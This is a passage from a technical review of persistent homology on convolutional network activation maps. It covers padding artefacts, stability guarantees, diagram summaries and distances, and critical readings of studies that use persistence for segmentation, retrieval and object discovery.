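The effects can also be lopsided. When a layer with a stride of 2 and a 3 by 3 filter receives a map with an even width, the filter reaches the zeros on the left but not those on the right. The standard input of 224 by 224 pixels causes this at every layer of a ResNet that shrinks the map. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained several networks on 225 by 225 pixels, which avoids the problem. The filters became more symmetrical, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.65% to 76.01%. They also tested symmetric padding, which repeats the values at the edge of the map instead of adding zeros, so that a constant input gives constant maps throughout.

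Networks can also learn to use the padding. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for filters whose responses along a border differ even from their most extreme responses elsewhere. They found such filters in all three networks they examined, at rates of 2.0% in ResNet-50, 2.7% in MobileNetV3 and 1.7% in GoogLeNet. These figures depend on the cut-off, and a slightly looser one raised the count in ResNet-50 from 81 to 193. In the examples they show, the distinctive response disappeared when they replaced the zeros with a mirror image of the map. One filter responded along the second row from the top, where its 3 by 3 window does not touch the padding, so the information must have come from an earlier layer. A border feature can therefore be learned in training and still be unrelated to what is in the photograph.

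One solution is to cut off the outermost cells before computing the diagram. In *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025), a study of networks that sharpen images, cropping the output evened out the error across padding methods. But *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) gives a reason to keep the border. It found a group of units in a network that responded strongly to every stimulus, and the group vanished when the researchers sampled only from the centre of the maps. They still kept the group in their main analysis because padding effects are part of how the network normally works. In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), networks without padding performed much worse near the border, which supports that choice.

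Whether to crop the map's border depends on the claim. Cropping makes sense for a claim about the content of the photograph, although removing a one-cell border from a 7 by 7 map discards nearly half of its cells. For a claim about everything the network computes, the border should be included in the diagram. In both cases it helps to run a blank image through the network first, because any features in the resulting maps come from padding and biases.

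### What the stability theorem guarantees

The changes so far are deliberate operations with known effects. For small changes of any other kind, the guarantee for lifetimes mentioned in the previous section comes from the stability theorem of Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2007), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*. If no value in a map changes by more than ε, then

bottleneck distance between the two diagrams ≤ ε

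To compute the bottleneck distance between two diagrams, we pair each point in either diagram with a point in the other or with the diagonal. The distance is the largest shift between paired points, using the pairing that makes this shift as small as possible.

The original theorem concerns continuous functions, but a cubical complex has a separate value for each cell. Skraba and Turner (2021), in *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, prove it for functions that are constant on each piece of a complex. Solomon and Bendich show that if two maps differ by at most ε at every pixel, they also differ by at most ε on every cell. In the V-construction, let v be the corner of a cell with the highest value in map f. In map g, the value at v is at most ε lower, and the cell's value is at least the value at v. The cell's value in f therefore exceeds its value in g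 by at most ε, and swapping the maps gives the same bound in the other direction.

If each value in the worked map changes by at most 0.4, the birth and death of the hole (2, 9) each move by at most 0.4, so its lifetime stays above 6. In general, changes of at most ε cannot remove a feature with a lifetime of more than 2ε, and any new feature they create has a lifetime of at most 2ε.

The theorem puts no useful limit on the number of short-lived features, so a small change to the map can greatly change feature counts and average lifetimes. For example, adding +0.001 and −0.001 to alternate cells of a 28 by 28 map of zeros, in a chequerboard pattern, increases the number of components in the V-construction's sublevel diagram from one to 392, although the bottleneck distance is only 0.001. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005) illustrate the same point in an earlier conference version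 of their paper, using two close functions, one with four critical values and the other with many.

A single extreme cell also counts as a large change. If one cell changes by 50, ε is 50, even if the rest of the map stays the same.

The theorem also compares two maps, not the images that produced them, and a network can amplify a small difference between images. Solomon and Bendich show that one filter can multiply the largest change by up to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For a 3 by 3 filter with 8 in the centre and −1 everywhere else, that sum is 16, so a change of 0.01 in the image can become 0.16 in the map. ReLU and max pooling never increase the largest change, but the factors of successive convolutions multiply. Ten layers with a factor of 3 give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Real changes are usually far below this worst case, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful in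 a deep layer.

The size of a change in pixel values is a poor guide to how much the diagram changes. When Turkeš and colleagues rotated their digits by 90 degrees, the average distance between the pixel values was 2,708, but the component diagrams changed by only 0.04. Random noise changed the pixels by 413 and the diagrams by 92. The noise also made classifiers that used these diagrams less accurate, but a classifier that used the raw pixels lost no accuracy. Persistent homology was less robust to noise here than the raw pixels, despite its reputation for robustness.

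### Normalising and averaging

The scale of a channel is partly arbitrary, so comparing channels or networks requires some normalisation. The simplest method is to divide each map by its own maximum. This removes differences in contrast, but it makes a weak response look as important as a strong one, because a maximum of 0.01 and a maximum of 10 both become 1. A single extreme cell also shrinks every other lifetime in its map, and a map of zeros can't be normalised this way because its maximum is zero.

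Dividing each channel by its own fixed number, such as its standard deviation over a large set of images, is usually better. This cancels the factor of 10 in the earlier example but keeps the difference between an image that excites the filter and one that doesn't. For a single channel in a single network, raw values are enough.

Averaging all the channels of a layer into one map saves computation, but the average can show only where the layer responds overall, not what any one filter responds to. If one channel gives 8, 0, 0 along a row and another gives 0, 0, 8, their average is 4, 0, 4, which has two peaks although each channel has only one. Before ReLU, positive and negative responses can also cancel. Padding effects are a particular problem because they occur at the same places in many channels, as in the traffic-light detector.

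| Choice | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | to study the filter's full response, including negative values | features that the next layer never receives |
| After ReLU | to study what the network passes on | the bias decides which features survive |
| Raw values | one channel in one network | lifetimes are not comparable between channels |
| Divided by the map's maximum | shape alone, whatever the strength | faint noise looks like a strong response |
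| Divided by a fixed number per channel | comparisons between channels or networks | the result depends on the images used to set the number |
| One diagram per channel | claims about a particular filter | thousands of diagrams, some with chance patterns |
| Average over channels | where the layer as a whole responds | merged or invented features, and stronger padding effects |

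## Summarising and comparing diagrams

The 512-channel layer in the earlier example produces 512,000 component diagrams and as many hole diagrams. Each diagram is a list of points, and the lists differ in length, so ordinary statistics do not apply. Even the average of two diagrams can be ambiguous. Suppose one diagram contains (0, 10) and (1, 11) and another contains (0, 11) and (1, 10). The four points are the corners of a square. Pairing them along the horizontal sides gives the average (0.5, 10) and (0.5, 11), while pairing them along the vertical sides gives an equally good average, (0, 10.5) and (1, 10.5).

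Researchers therefore convert each diagram into a fixed set of numbers, or measure the distance between two diagrams directly. The 3 by 5 map from earlier is small enough to do both by hand. Its sublevel filtration gave one component that never dies, four finite components (one at (1, 8) and three at (1, 2)), and a hole at (2, 9).

### Single numbers

Let feature i be born at bᵢ and die at dᵢ. The simplest summary counts the features whose lifetime exceeds a cut-off c:

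N(c) = number of features with |dᵢ − bᵢ| > c

Total persistence adds up the lifetimes:

TP = Σ |dᵢ − bᵢ|

Persistent entropy measures how evenly the features share that total:

E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |dᵢ − bᵢ| / TP

The finite components of the small map have lifetimes of 7, 1, 1 and 1. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps all four, while a cut-off of 2 keeps only the first. Their total persistence is 10, so their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of about 0.94 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). The maximum for four features is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which occurs when their lifetimes are equal. The hole diagram has a total persistence of 7. Its entropy is 0, as it is for any diagram with a single finite feature.

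Multiplying a map by 10 multiplies total persistence by 10 but leaves entropy unchanged, because each bar's share of the total stays the same. Entropy is therefore useful for comparing channels, whose scale is partly arbitrary, but a faint pattern has the same entropy as a stronger copy of it.

Another option is to add up only the longest lifetimes. Montúfar, Otter and Wang (2020), in *Can neural networks learn persistent homology features?*, used the sums of the longest one, two, three and four lifetimes, which belong to a family called tropical coordinates. For the small map these sums are 7, 8, 9 and 10. They trained a small convolutional network that predicted such sums fairly precisely from photographs and handwritten digits. The network was less accurate on the mean lifetime, which may be because the mean depends on how many short-lived features there are, although Montúfar and colleagues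 expect better tuning to help.

### Curves and images

A Betti curve keeps more detail by counting the features present at each threshold t:

β(t) = number of features with bᵢ ≤ t < dᵢ

For a superlevel filtration, the condition becomes dᵢ < t ≤ bᵢ. On the small map, β₀ is 5 at threshold 1 and 2 at threshold 2, while β₁ is 0 at threshold 1 and 1 at threshold 2. Coskunuzer and Akçora consider the Betti curve the easiest summary to interpret, and a program can calculate it without computing a diagram. The area under the β₀ curve, excluding the component that never dies, equals total persistence. Four components last from 1 to 2 and one lasts from 2 to 8, so the area is 4 + 6 = 10.

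Software stores the curve at a fixed list of thresholds, and Coskunuzer and Akçora suggest 50 to 100 for images. With too few, a feature can appear and disappear between two consecutive thresholds. For example, sampling the small map at 0, 3, 6 and 9 gives 1, 2, 2 and 1 components and misses all three short-lived ones.

The persistence landscape, whose norm served as the complexity score in one of the nine-disc experiments, starts with a function for each point of the diagram:

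Λᵢ(t) = max(0, (dᵢ − bᵢ)/2 − |t − (bᵢ + dᵢ)/2|)

The graph of this function is a tent over the interval from birth to death, and its height is half the lifetime. The first landscape, λ₁(t), is the height of the tallest tent at t, the second is the height of the next tallest, and so on. On the small map, the tent for (1, 8) reaches 3.5 and the three tents for (1, 2) reach 0.5. The short tents never rise above the long one, so the first landscape would be the same without them. Many applications keep only the first two landscapes, which here would be the same whether there was one short-lived component or three.

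A silhouette is a single curve, the average of all the tents weighted by lifetime to the power p. At t = 4.5, where only the long tent is above zero, the silhouette is 1.64 for p = ½, 2.45 for p = 1 and 3.30 for p = 2. A higher p therefore brings the curve closer to the tent of the longest-lived feature.

A persistence image is a blurred picture of the diagram. Each point becomes a bell-shaped bump φᵢ with a volume of 1, centred at (bᵢ, dᵢ) and multiplied by a weight wᵢ, which is usually the lifetime. The value of each square in a grid is the volume above it:

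I(r, s) = ∫∫ Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y) dx dy, taken over square (r, s)

The small map gives a volume of 7 around (1, 8) and a volume of 3 around (1, 2), where three bumps coincide. The user has to choose the grid, the weights and the width of the bumps. Wide bumps merge neighbouring points, but if the bumps are narrow, a small shift can move a feature into a different square.

### Distances between diagrams

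The bottleneck distance from the previous section compares two diagrams by the largest shift between paired points. The p-Wasserstein distance uses the same kind of pairing but combines all the shifts. If the cost of a pair is the larger of its shift in birth and its shift in death, then

W_p = min over pairings of (Σ costᵖ)^(1/p)

The nearest point on the diagonal to (2, 9) is (5.5, 5.5), which changes both coordinates by 3.5. A diagram that holds only (2, 9) therefore has bottleneck distance 3.5 from the empty diagram. In general, a point's distance from the diagonal is half its lifetime. Components that never die pair with each other, and the distance between two of them is the difference between their births.

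The two distances respond differently to short-lived features. The finite components of the small map differ from a diagram that has only (1, 8) by three extra points, each 0.5 from the diagonal, so the bottleneck distance is 0.5 and the 1-Wasserstein distance is 1.5. With 300 such points, the bottleneck distance would still be 0.5 but the 1-Wasserstein distance would be 150. Coskunuzer and Akçora therefore suggest the bottleneck distance when a few prominent features matter, and the Wasserstein distance with p = 1 or 2 when the pattern lies in many small ones.

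Distances between diagrams avoid the choices that go into a curve or an image, but they take a lot of computation when there are many diagrams. Comparing all 512,000 component diagrams with one another would take about 131 billion distance calculations, whereas summarising them takes one calculation per diagram.

### Stable and unstable summaries

The stability theorem's guarantee extends to a summary only if a small bottleneck distance between diagrams forces a small change in the summary. The earlier chequerboard, a 28 by 28 map that alternates between +0.001 and −0.001, is a good test because its diagram is only 0.001 from the diagram of a map of zeros.

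| Summary of the components | Map of zeros | Chequerboard | Chequerboard, ten times fainter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of finite components | 0 | 391 | 391 |
| Persistent entropy | undefined | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| Highest value of the Betti curve | 1 | 392 | 392 |
| Total persistence | 0 | 0.782 | 0.0782 |
| Highest value of the first landscape | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The first three summaries change abruptly no matter how faint the pattern is. The landscape changes by at most the bottleneck distance. Total persistence shrinks as the pattern gets fainter, but it adds up hundreds of tiny lifetimes, so its stability guarantee uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is also a sum. The sum of the k longest lifetimes is safer because it changes by at most 2k times the bottleneck distance.

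Coskunuzer and Akçora call Betti curves generally unstable, while *CuMPerLay* describes them as unstable in bottleneck distance but stable in 1-Wasserstein distance. The chequerboard shows how both can be right. Its Betti curve is 392 high but only 0.002 wide, so the area between it and the curve for the map of zeros is about 0.78, and that area shrinks as the pattern fades. However, the heights of two Betti curves at a single threshold can differ greatly even when the maps are almost the same.

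Entropy needs similar care. Ahrillou Abraray (2026) notes in *Enhancing Computer Vision Models Using Persistent Homology-Based Descriptors* that it is continuous under certain conditions. These conditions are necessary because when a map is nearly blank, its total persistence is close to zero and rounding errors can determine the shares. After ReLU, many channels are nearly blank for a given image, so it makes sense to exclude maps with very low total persistence before averaging entropies.

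Coskunuzer and Akçora also list silhouettes and persistence images as stable. Persistence images are stable only if their weights fall to zero at the diagonal, as lifetimes do. With equal weights, a feature with lifetime 0.002 would add as large a bump as one with lifetime 7. When p is low, many short-lived features can distort a silhouette. With p = ½, adding 391 features of lifetime 0.002 to a diagram that contains only (1, 8) lowers the silhouette's peak from 3.5 to 0.46.

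### The component that never dies

A component that never dies has an infinite lifetime, which would make total persistence infinite. The usual remedies are to leave the component out, as Ahrillou Abraray does, or to end it where the filtration ends. The results for the small map differ considerably:

| Filtration | Component left out | Component ended at the last threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sublevel, weak responses first | total 10, entropy 0.94 | total 19, entropy 1.19 |
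| Superlevel, strong responses first | total 6, entropy 0 | total 15, entropy 0.67 |

The choice matters most for a superlevel filtration, because the component that never dies is the strongest peak. If a map has a single peak of 9 on a background of zeros, leaving out that component gives a total of 0, the same as for a blank map. Ending the component at the map's lowest value gives a total of 9. The second convention is clearly better for questions about how strongly a filter responds.

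Some programs replace the infinite death of a component with a constant slightly above the largest finite death in the whole dataset. One extreme map then lengthens the lifetime of that component in every other map. If the constant is 200, a sublevel component born at 0 gets a lifetime of 200 even in a map whose values never exceed 5.

### Combining channels and images

There are two main ways to combine a layer's diagrams. Pooling puts the points from all the channels into one diagram and summarises that. Concatenation summarises each channel separately and joins the results end to end. For Betti curves and total persistence, the pooled summary is the sum of the channels' summaries, but this is not true of entropy. If one channel has a single lifetime of 7 and another has three lifetimes of 1, their separate entropies are 0 and 1.10, but the pooled entropy is 0.94.

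Ali, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Effects of Persistence Barcodes Aggregation and Feature Concatenation*, compared ways of summarising persistence diagrams on medical scans. One task was to distinguish two types of liver tumour in 204 CT scans. They took 15 slices from each scan, computed a cubical diagram for each slice, and tried several summaries with 19 types of classifier. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier on 40 test scans.

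| Summary | Pooled | Concatenated |
|---|---|---|
| Betti curve | 70.0% | 92.5% |
| Entropy curve | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Statistics of births, deaths and lifetimes | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Landscape | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Tropical coordinates | 60.0% | 77.5% |

Ali and colleagues recommend concatenation, and four of the five summaries did better with it here, but the statistics did better after pooling. On kidney scans, the best cubical results were 77.5% for pooling and 82.5% for concatenation, a difference of two scans, as each scan counts for 2.5 percentage points. Picking the best of many classifiers also favours lucky results in a test set this small.

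Slices of a scan are only a rough analogy for channels. Concatenation is reasonable within one network, because a given channel uses the same filter for every image. It does not work across separately trained networks, because channel 17 in one has no particular relation to channel 17 in another. Comparing networks requires a summary that does not depend on channel order, such as the median and quartiles of total persistence across channels. Concatenation also gives each image 102,400 numbers if there are 512 channels, 100 thresholds and two Betti curves per channel, and a classifier can easily find accidental patterns in them if there are only 1,000 images.

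Pooling and concatenation both keep each channel's own features, unlike averaging the maps before computing a diagram.

Averaging a channel's total persistence over images hides how much it varies from image to image. A channel with a total persistence of 10 on each of 100 images has the same mean as a channel with 1,000 on one image and 0 on the other 99. The median distinguishes them, because it is 10 for the first channel, which responds to every image, and 0 for the second, which responds to only one.

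### Noise or texture

Whether to discard short-lived features depends on the purpose of the analysis. Montúfar and colleagues say that the longest lifetimes matter for inferring the shape of an underlying object, but that the useful points may lie closer to the diagonal when the goal is to tell groups of data apart. Coskunuzer and Akçora similarly suggest Betti curves or silhouettes with p of at most ½ for data in which the "noise" carries information.

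In histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, an image can contain hundreds of cell nuclei, so the number of small dark regions at each threshold may be more informative than the lifetime of any one of them. Coskunuzer and Akçora present cancer detection in such images as a successful use of cubical persistence. *CuMPerLay* argues that in images generally, most of the topological signal comes from the density of small features.

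The results on the liver scans fit this view. With concatenation, Betti curves reached 92.5%, while landscapes, which emphasise long lifetimes, reached 72.5%. On the kidney scans, however, both reached 80.0%.

Ahrillou Abraray's experiments with PHG-Net show how much the cut-off can matter. In this existing design, a small network processes the diagram of the input image and adjusts the layers of an ordinary image classifier. A cut-off of 10 worked well for photographs of skin lesions with brightness from 0 to 255. After brightness was rescaled to roughly −2.5 to 2.5, the same cut-off removed every point, so Ahrillou Abraray reduced it to about 0.2. On CIFAR-100, which contains everyday objects, halving the cut-off to about 0.1 raised accuracy from 83.16% to 85.10%. Ahrillou Abraray concludes that short-lived components are informative in this dataset. However, the diagrams as a whole added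 little. Averaged over three runs, ResNet-50 scored 86.36% with them and 86.29% without.

These studies all concern input images, and a hidden channel may behave differently. Many small components in a channel's map could be a response to grass or fabric, or just meaningless fluctuations. It is safer to keep every feature at first and report the result at several cut-offs, each expressed in units of the channel's typical variation, because a conclusion that holds at only one cut-off is weak.

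### Filtering by two functions at once

A single filtration of pixel values measures contrast but not width. Multiparameter persistence addresses such limits by filtering with several functions together. With two functions f and g, the shape at thresholds s and t is

K(s, t) = cells with f ≤ s and g ≤ t

The functions could be the red and blue values of a photograph. In another version, s is a brightness threshold and the shape includes every pixel within t steps of a pixel whose brightness is at or below s. A wide hole takes more steps to fill than a narrow one, so the result reflects both contrast and size.

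With two thresholds, a feature may not have a single birth. Suppose two neighbouring cells have the values (1, 4) and (2, 3) for f and g. At thresholds (1, 4) only the first cell is present, at (2, 3) only the second, and at (2, 4) they form one component. Neither of the first two pairs comes before the other, so the component has no unique birth to plot, and there is no complete equivalent of a persistence diagram.

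*CuMPerLay* (the name of both the paper and its method) avoids this problem by fixing s and varying t, which gives an ordinary filtration, with an ordinary diagram, for each value of s. It summarises each of these slices with a silhouette and joins the silhouettes into one list. If the summary of one slice is stable, the joined summary is stable too. Training adjusts the power p and the 100 values of t at which the method samples each silhouette.

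The method also learns the filtration. A small convolutional network, the decoder, takes an image or the activations of a hidden layer and produces eight maps, one per slice, with values rounded to a fixed number of levels. A penalty during training encourages the slices to nest, as a two-way filtration requires. The method then computes and summarises the diagrams, and uses the summaries to rescale and shift the channels of the original layer.

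The team added this module after every block of Swin Transformer V2, an image network that applies attention within small windows, and put another on the input image. The decoder mixes and enlarges the hidden channels before any topology is computed, so the diagrams describe the decoder's maps and not individual activation maps, and a hole in a decoder map need not correspond to a hole in any channel.

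The table compares the results on eye photographs (healthy or glaucoma), mammograms (benign or malignant) and skin lesions (seven types). Each entry gives accuracy and then AUC. The methods in the first two rows use only the topology of the input image, with filtrations fixed in advance.

| Method | Eyes | Mammograms | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology alone, one function | 74.3%, 0.815 | 61.7%, 0.617 | 62.3%, 0.764 |
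| Topology alone, several functions | 76.4%, 0.832 | 63.1%, 0.644 | 63.3%, 0.812 |
| Swin alone | 82.7%, 0.922 | 66.8%, 0.742 | 84.4%, 0.955 |
| Swin with one-function modules | 83.0%, 0.929 | 68.5%, 0.756 | 82.3%, 0.961 |
| Swin with two-function modules | 84.6%, 0.929 | 68.3%, 0.763 | 83.5%, 0.965 |

Using several functions helps consistently when topology is the only information used. Inside Swin, the gains are smaller and less consistent, and plain Swin has the highest accuracy in the table on skin lesions. In a separate set of four runs, the two-function modules raised mean accuracy from 82.67% to 83.02% on skin lesions and from 68.47% to 69.60% on mammograms. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviations of plain Swin's accuracy across runs, which were 1.26 and 1.76 points respectively.

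*CuMPerLay* reports that the method helps particularly when training data are scarce, but the evidence is mixed. With 5% of the training images, plain Swin had the higher mean AUC on both skin lesions and mammograms. With 10%, the two-function version was ahead on mammograms (0.643 against 0.606) and behind on skin lesions (0.907 against 0.915).

The largest improvement came in a different task, labelling every pixel of everyday photographs. For a U-Net trained from scratch, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 24.0% to 26.0% with one function and to 30.4% with two. Some of this improvement could come from extra capacity rather than topology, because the modules also add decoders and other trainable parts. The ablation study varies the summaries and training penalties but does not replace the persistence step with an ordinary layer of similar size, so it cannot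 rule this out.

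## Matching components and holes to image content

To learn what components and holes correspond to in an image, researchers have to trace them from the persistence diagram back to the activation map and compare the regions there with something known about the image, such as the outline of an object or the position of a person. A persistence module can make a network more accurate without this step. Few studies have made this comparison with hidden activations, and most of those add or pool the channels first. More have used maps at or near the network's output.

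For components, persistence also has a simple rival. Every component in a superlevel filtration starts at a local maximum, so one could just list the local maxima and rank them by height. The two rankings can differ, as in this row of a map:

```
0  8  7  9  0  0  5  0
```

Ranking the peaks by height gives 9, 8, 5. Ranking them by lifetime gives 9, 5, 8, because the 8 merges with the 9 at level 7 and so has a lifetime of only 1. The top two peaks by height are parts of the same region, while the top two by lifetime come from different regions. A cruder rule that discards any peak within two cells of a higher one keeps the same two peaks as lifetime does here. Computer vision has long used such rules, called non-maximum suppression. They depend on the distance between peaks, whereas persistence depends on the depth of the valley between them, so if two objects are close together but separated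 by a deep valley, non-maximum suppression can discard one while persistence keeps both.

### Persistent peaks as starting points for objects

Vo, Pérez and Ponce (2020), in *Toward Unsupervised, Multi-Object Discovery in Large-Scale Image Collections*, used persistence to find objects in photographs without labelled boxes. They passed each photograph through VGG16 or VGG19, networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and summed all the channels of a layer into a single map. They ranked the peaks of this map by lifetime. Each cell had four neighbours, so this is the superlevel filtration in the V-construction, restricted to components. They ended the highest peak's component at the lowest value in the map.

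Sums of channels are noisy, so cells below 30% of the map's maximum were removed first. Up to 20 peaks were kept after non-maximum suppression in windows of 3 by 3 cells.

The method uses persistence only to choose the peaks it starts from. For each peak, it builds a second map of how closely the channel values at each position resemble those at the peak. It cuts this map at 50 thresholds and each time draws a box around the connected region that contains the peak. Two layers of the network together gave an average of 760 boxes per photograph on one dataset. A search through the whole collection then selects boxes that resemble boxes in other photographs.

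The table shows how often the search found an object with boxes from different methods. A photograph counts as correct if the intersection of a chosen box and a true box is more than half their union. The first collection has 300 photographs of aeroplanes, cars and horses, the second has 463 of six kinds of object seen from the left or right, and the third has 3,550 of more varied scenes.

| Source of the boxes | Object Discovery | VOC_6x2 | VOC_all |
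|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeboxes | 81.4% | 55.2% | 32.6% |
| Selective search | 81.3% | 57.8% | 33.0% |
| Randomized Prim | 82.5% | 70.6% | 44.5% |
| Persistent peaks | 87.8% | 69.2% | 48.7% |

Persistent peaks did best on two of the three collections, even though randomized Prim was trained on labelled boxes. However, the three other methods use edges, colour and texture, while the persistent peaks come from a trained network, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of persistence from that of better features.

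Other results in the paper suggest that the ranking by lifetime is not critical. When Vo and colleagues raised the limit from 20 peaks to 50, which let in peaks with shorter lifetimes, accuracy on VOC_6x2 went from 73.6% to 73.3% for searches within one class at a time, an easier setting. The later search seems to work even from poor starting points.

They also compared the whole system with a method by Wei and colleagues, which clusters strongly activated positions and does not use persistence. With VGG19 features on VOC_all, the persistent peaks scored 49.3% against 43.4% for Wei's method when the collection mixed all classes, but 46.7% against 48.7% within single classes. With VGG16 features on six kinds of object that the network had not learned to classify, they scored 63.0% against 74.3% within single classes. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the differences in score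 to persistence.

Only a little over 8% of the boxes on VOC_all overlapped an object well enough to count. The share of peaks that lie on objects may be higher, because each peak produces many nested boxes and most of these will be too small or too large. The results therefore don't show how often a long-lived peak lies on an object. They support only the weaker claim that the most persistent peaks of a summed map include enough good starting points for a search to find the object. Some of this success may come from the architecture, since Cao and Wu's untrained ResNet-50 also located objects from a sum of its channels.

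### Stable regions in single channels

Summing the channels hides what each filter responds to. Siméoni, Avrithis and Chum (2019), in *Local Features and Visual Words Emerge in Activations*, kept the channels separate, so their work comes closest to testing individual activation maps. They wanted to find photographs of the same building in a large collection.

They looked for maximally stable extremal regions (MSERs), which Jiří Matas and colleagues introduced for photographs in 2002. An extremal region is a connected region whose cells all have higher values than the cells just outside it, so it is a component of the superlevel filtration at some threshold. As the threshold falls, these regions grow and merge, forming a tree that both persistence and MSER use. Persistence ranks peaks by lifetime, while MSER selects regions whose area hardly changes as the threshold varies around some value.

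A component can have a long lifetime but an unstable area. Suppose a peak has a summit of 9 and its values fall by 1 with each step outwards, diagonals included. It covers 1 cell at threshold 9, 9 cells at 8 and 25 at 7. By contrast, a block of 3 by 3 cells, all with the value 3 on a background of zeros, has a lifetime of at most 3, but its area is perfectly stable because it covers the same nine cells at every threshold from 3 down to just above 0. MSER can also return several nested regions around one summit, where a persistence diagram has a single point. A finding about MSERs therefore applies to some superlevel components, but not necessarily the long-lived ones.

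Siméoni and colleagues found the regions in every channel of the last convolutional layer and replaced each with an ellipse that has the same centre and spread. They then compared two photographs by pairing regions from the same channel, on the assumption that a channel responds to the same kind of structure in both. Two numbers describe an ellipse's centre and three describe its spread, so one pair of ellipses is enough to calculate a candidate transformation that shifts, stretches and shears one photograph onto the other. The score is the number of other pairs consistent with that transformation. The location of each region's maximum would supply only two numbers, so the same calculation would need three pairs.

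However, the ellipse does not show whether a region has a hole. A thin ring with a radius of 5 cells and a filled disc with a radius of about 7 cells have the same spread, so they have the same ellipse.

The method re-ranked the 100 best matches from an ordinary search. The table shows the mean average precision on the medium-difficulty versions of two standard tests. This score is high when the correct photographs come first.

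| Network and search | Oxford, before and after | Paris, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, trained on ImageNet only | 44.8, 51.1 | 65.7, 66.2 |
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet only | 44.4, 49.6 | 69.0, 69.7 |
| ResNet-101, trained for retrieval | 65.3, 65.3 | 77.3, 77.4 |
| The same, with diffusion | 70.1, 75.0 | 89.1, 89.3 |

Diffusion, a further re-ranking step, starts from the top few results and spreads through a graph of similar images, so it works better when those top results contain fewer wrong matches. Without diffusion, using the regions did not improve the score of the network trained for retrieval, and in some other settings it lowered the score by up to about one point. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to the small number of channels and to many channels responding to the same things.

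The gains on Oxford are still good evidence that regions in single channels are repeatable. Photographs of the same building had more pairs of regions that agreed on a single alignment than photographs of different buildings did, which would be unlikely if the regions' positions were accidental. This doesn't show what each region represents, since a filter could respond consistently to the same patch of shadow beneath a roof as easily as to a window. The experiments also don't show whether persistent components would have done better or worse than MSERs.

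Both lines of work have since adopted other methods. Oriane Siméoni, Huy Vo and others worked together on LOST (2021), which finds objects with a vision transformer trained without labels. It starts from a patch that resembles few others in the image and does not use persistence. General segmentation models such as Segment Anything can now outline objects directly, and image retrieval has turned towards networks that learn to match local features.

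### Persistence on hidden maps inside a network

Published examples of cubical persistence computed on hidden maps are hard to find. The layer-by-layer studies that Ballester and colleagues survey build their filtrations from point clouds, and *CuMPerLay* computes its diagrams on new maps that a decoder makes from the hidden channels. *Conformable Convolution for Topologically Aware Learning of Complex Anatomical Structures* (Yeganeh, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) is a clearer example, although it too pools the channels into one map.

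Their networks mark blood vessels, cells or nerve tissue in medical images, where a one-pixel gap can cut a vessel in two. The basic network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image through several layers and then enlarges it again to label every pixel. At its narrowest point they inserted a layer that works as follows:

1. It pools all the channels into a single map and computes the components of a cubical filtration.
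2. It discards components whose lifetime is below a cut-off.
3. It marks the birth and death pixels of the remaining components and blurs the marks slightly.
4. It multiplies every channel by the blurred marks and adds the result to the original channel, which strengthens the marked places.
5. It uses the strengthened channels to decide where a convolution should take its samples, in place of a fixed square.

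They tested the parts of this design on CHASE, a set of 28 photographs of the retina. The errors in the table are differences between the number of components or holes in the network's output and the number in the true vessel outline. Any spread given is the standard deviation over three runs.

| Version | Error in components | Error in holes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 26.9 | 2.7 |
| With the complete layer | 21.6 ± 3.0 | 2.1 ± 0.4 |
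| Without the lifetime cut-off | 32.7 ± 1.1 | 3.2 ± 0.5 |
| Without the blurring | 23.4 ± 1.4 | 3.0 ± 0.3 |
| Without adding the original channels | 24.8 ± 0.9 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |

The lifetime cut-off matters most, since without it the layer is worse than no layer. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that lifetime separates useful peaks of a hidden map from useless ones. But the cut-off also reduces the number of marks, which may account for part of the effect. A 28 by 28 map of random values has about 160 components, and their birth and death pixels could cover some 40% of the map. A cut-off on peak height would also reduce the number of marks, but Yeganeh and colleagues do not report one.

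Deformable convolution, an existing layer that also learns where to sample but uses no topology, had an error in components of 24.1 ± 1.7 on the retinal images, against 21.6 ± 3.0 for the topological layer. It therefore achieved more than half of the topological layer's improvement over the plain U-Net without using persistence. On images of colon cancer cells, the topological layer had fewer errors in components (5.95 against 8.20) but a slightly lower Dice score (94.6% against 95.8%), which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

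The marks that Yeganeh and colleagues describe as the starting and ending points of vessels may lie elsewhere. If strong responses enter first, the birth pixel is a peak, which could be in the middle of a vessel, and the death pixel is a saddle, which could be at a gap in the vessel or in the background beside it. The experiments show that strengthening these places helps the network keep vessels connected, but they do not measure how many of the places lie on vessels.

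### Peaks in the output

An output map shows where the network places a person, a defect or a polyp, but not how the hidden channels represent the photograph. Because training pushes the output map towards known answers, its components are likely to match objects. It is therefore more useful to ask what persistence adds in these studies.

The crowd-counting method of Abousamra and colleagues, which raises some peaks of the output and lowers others, gives a fairly clean answer. During training it divides each photograph into patches. For a patch with c people, it adds this penalty:

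penalty = −(sum of the c longest lifetimes) + (sum of the other lifetimes)

If a patch has two people and three peaks, with lifetimes of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the penalty is −0.7 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.8. Training lowers it by making the first two peaks stand out more and removing the third. The penalty doesn't depend on where the peaks are, so a patch with two peaks in the wrong places can still have the lowest possible penalty. The network learns the positions from a second, ordinary penalty that compares the map with the labelled dots pixel by pixel.

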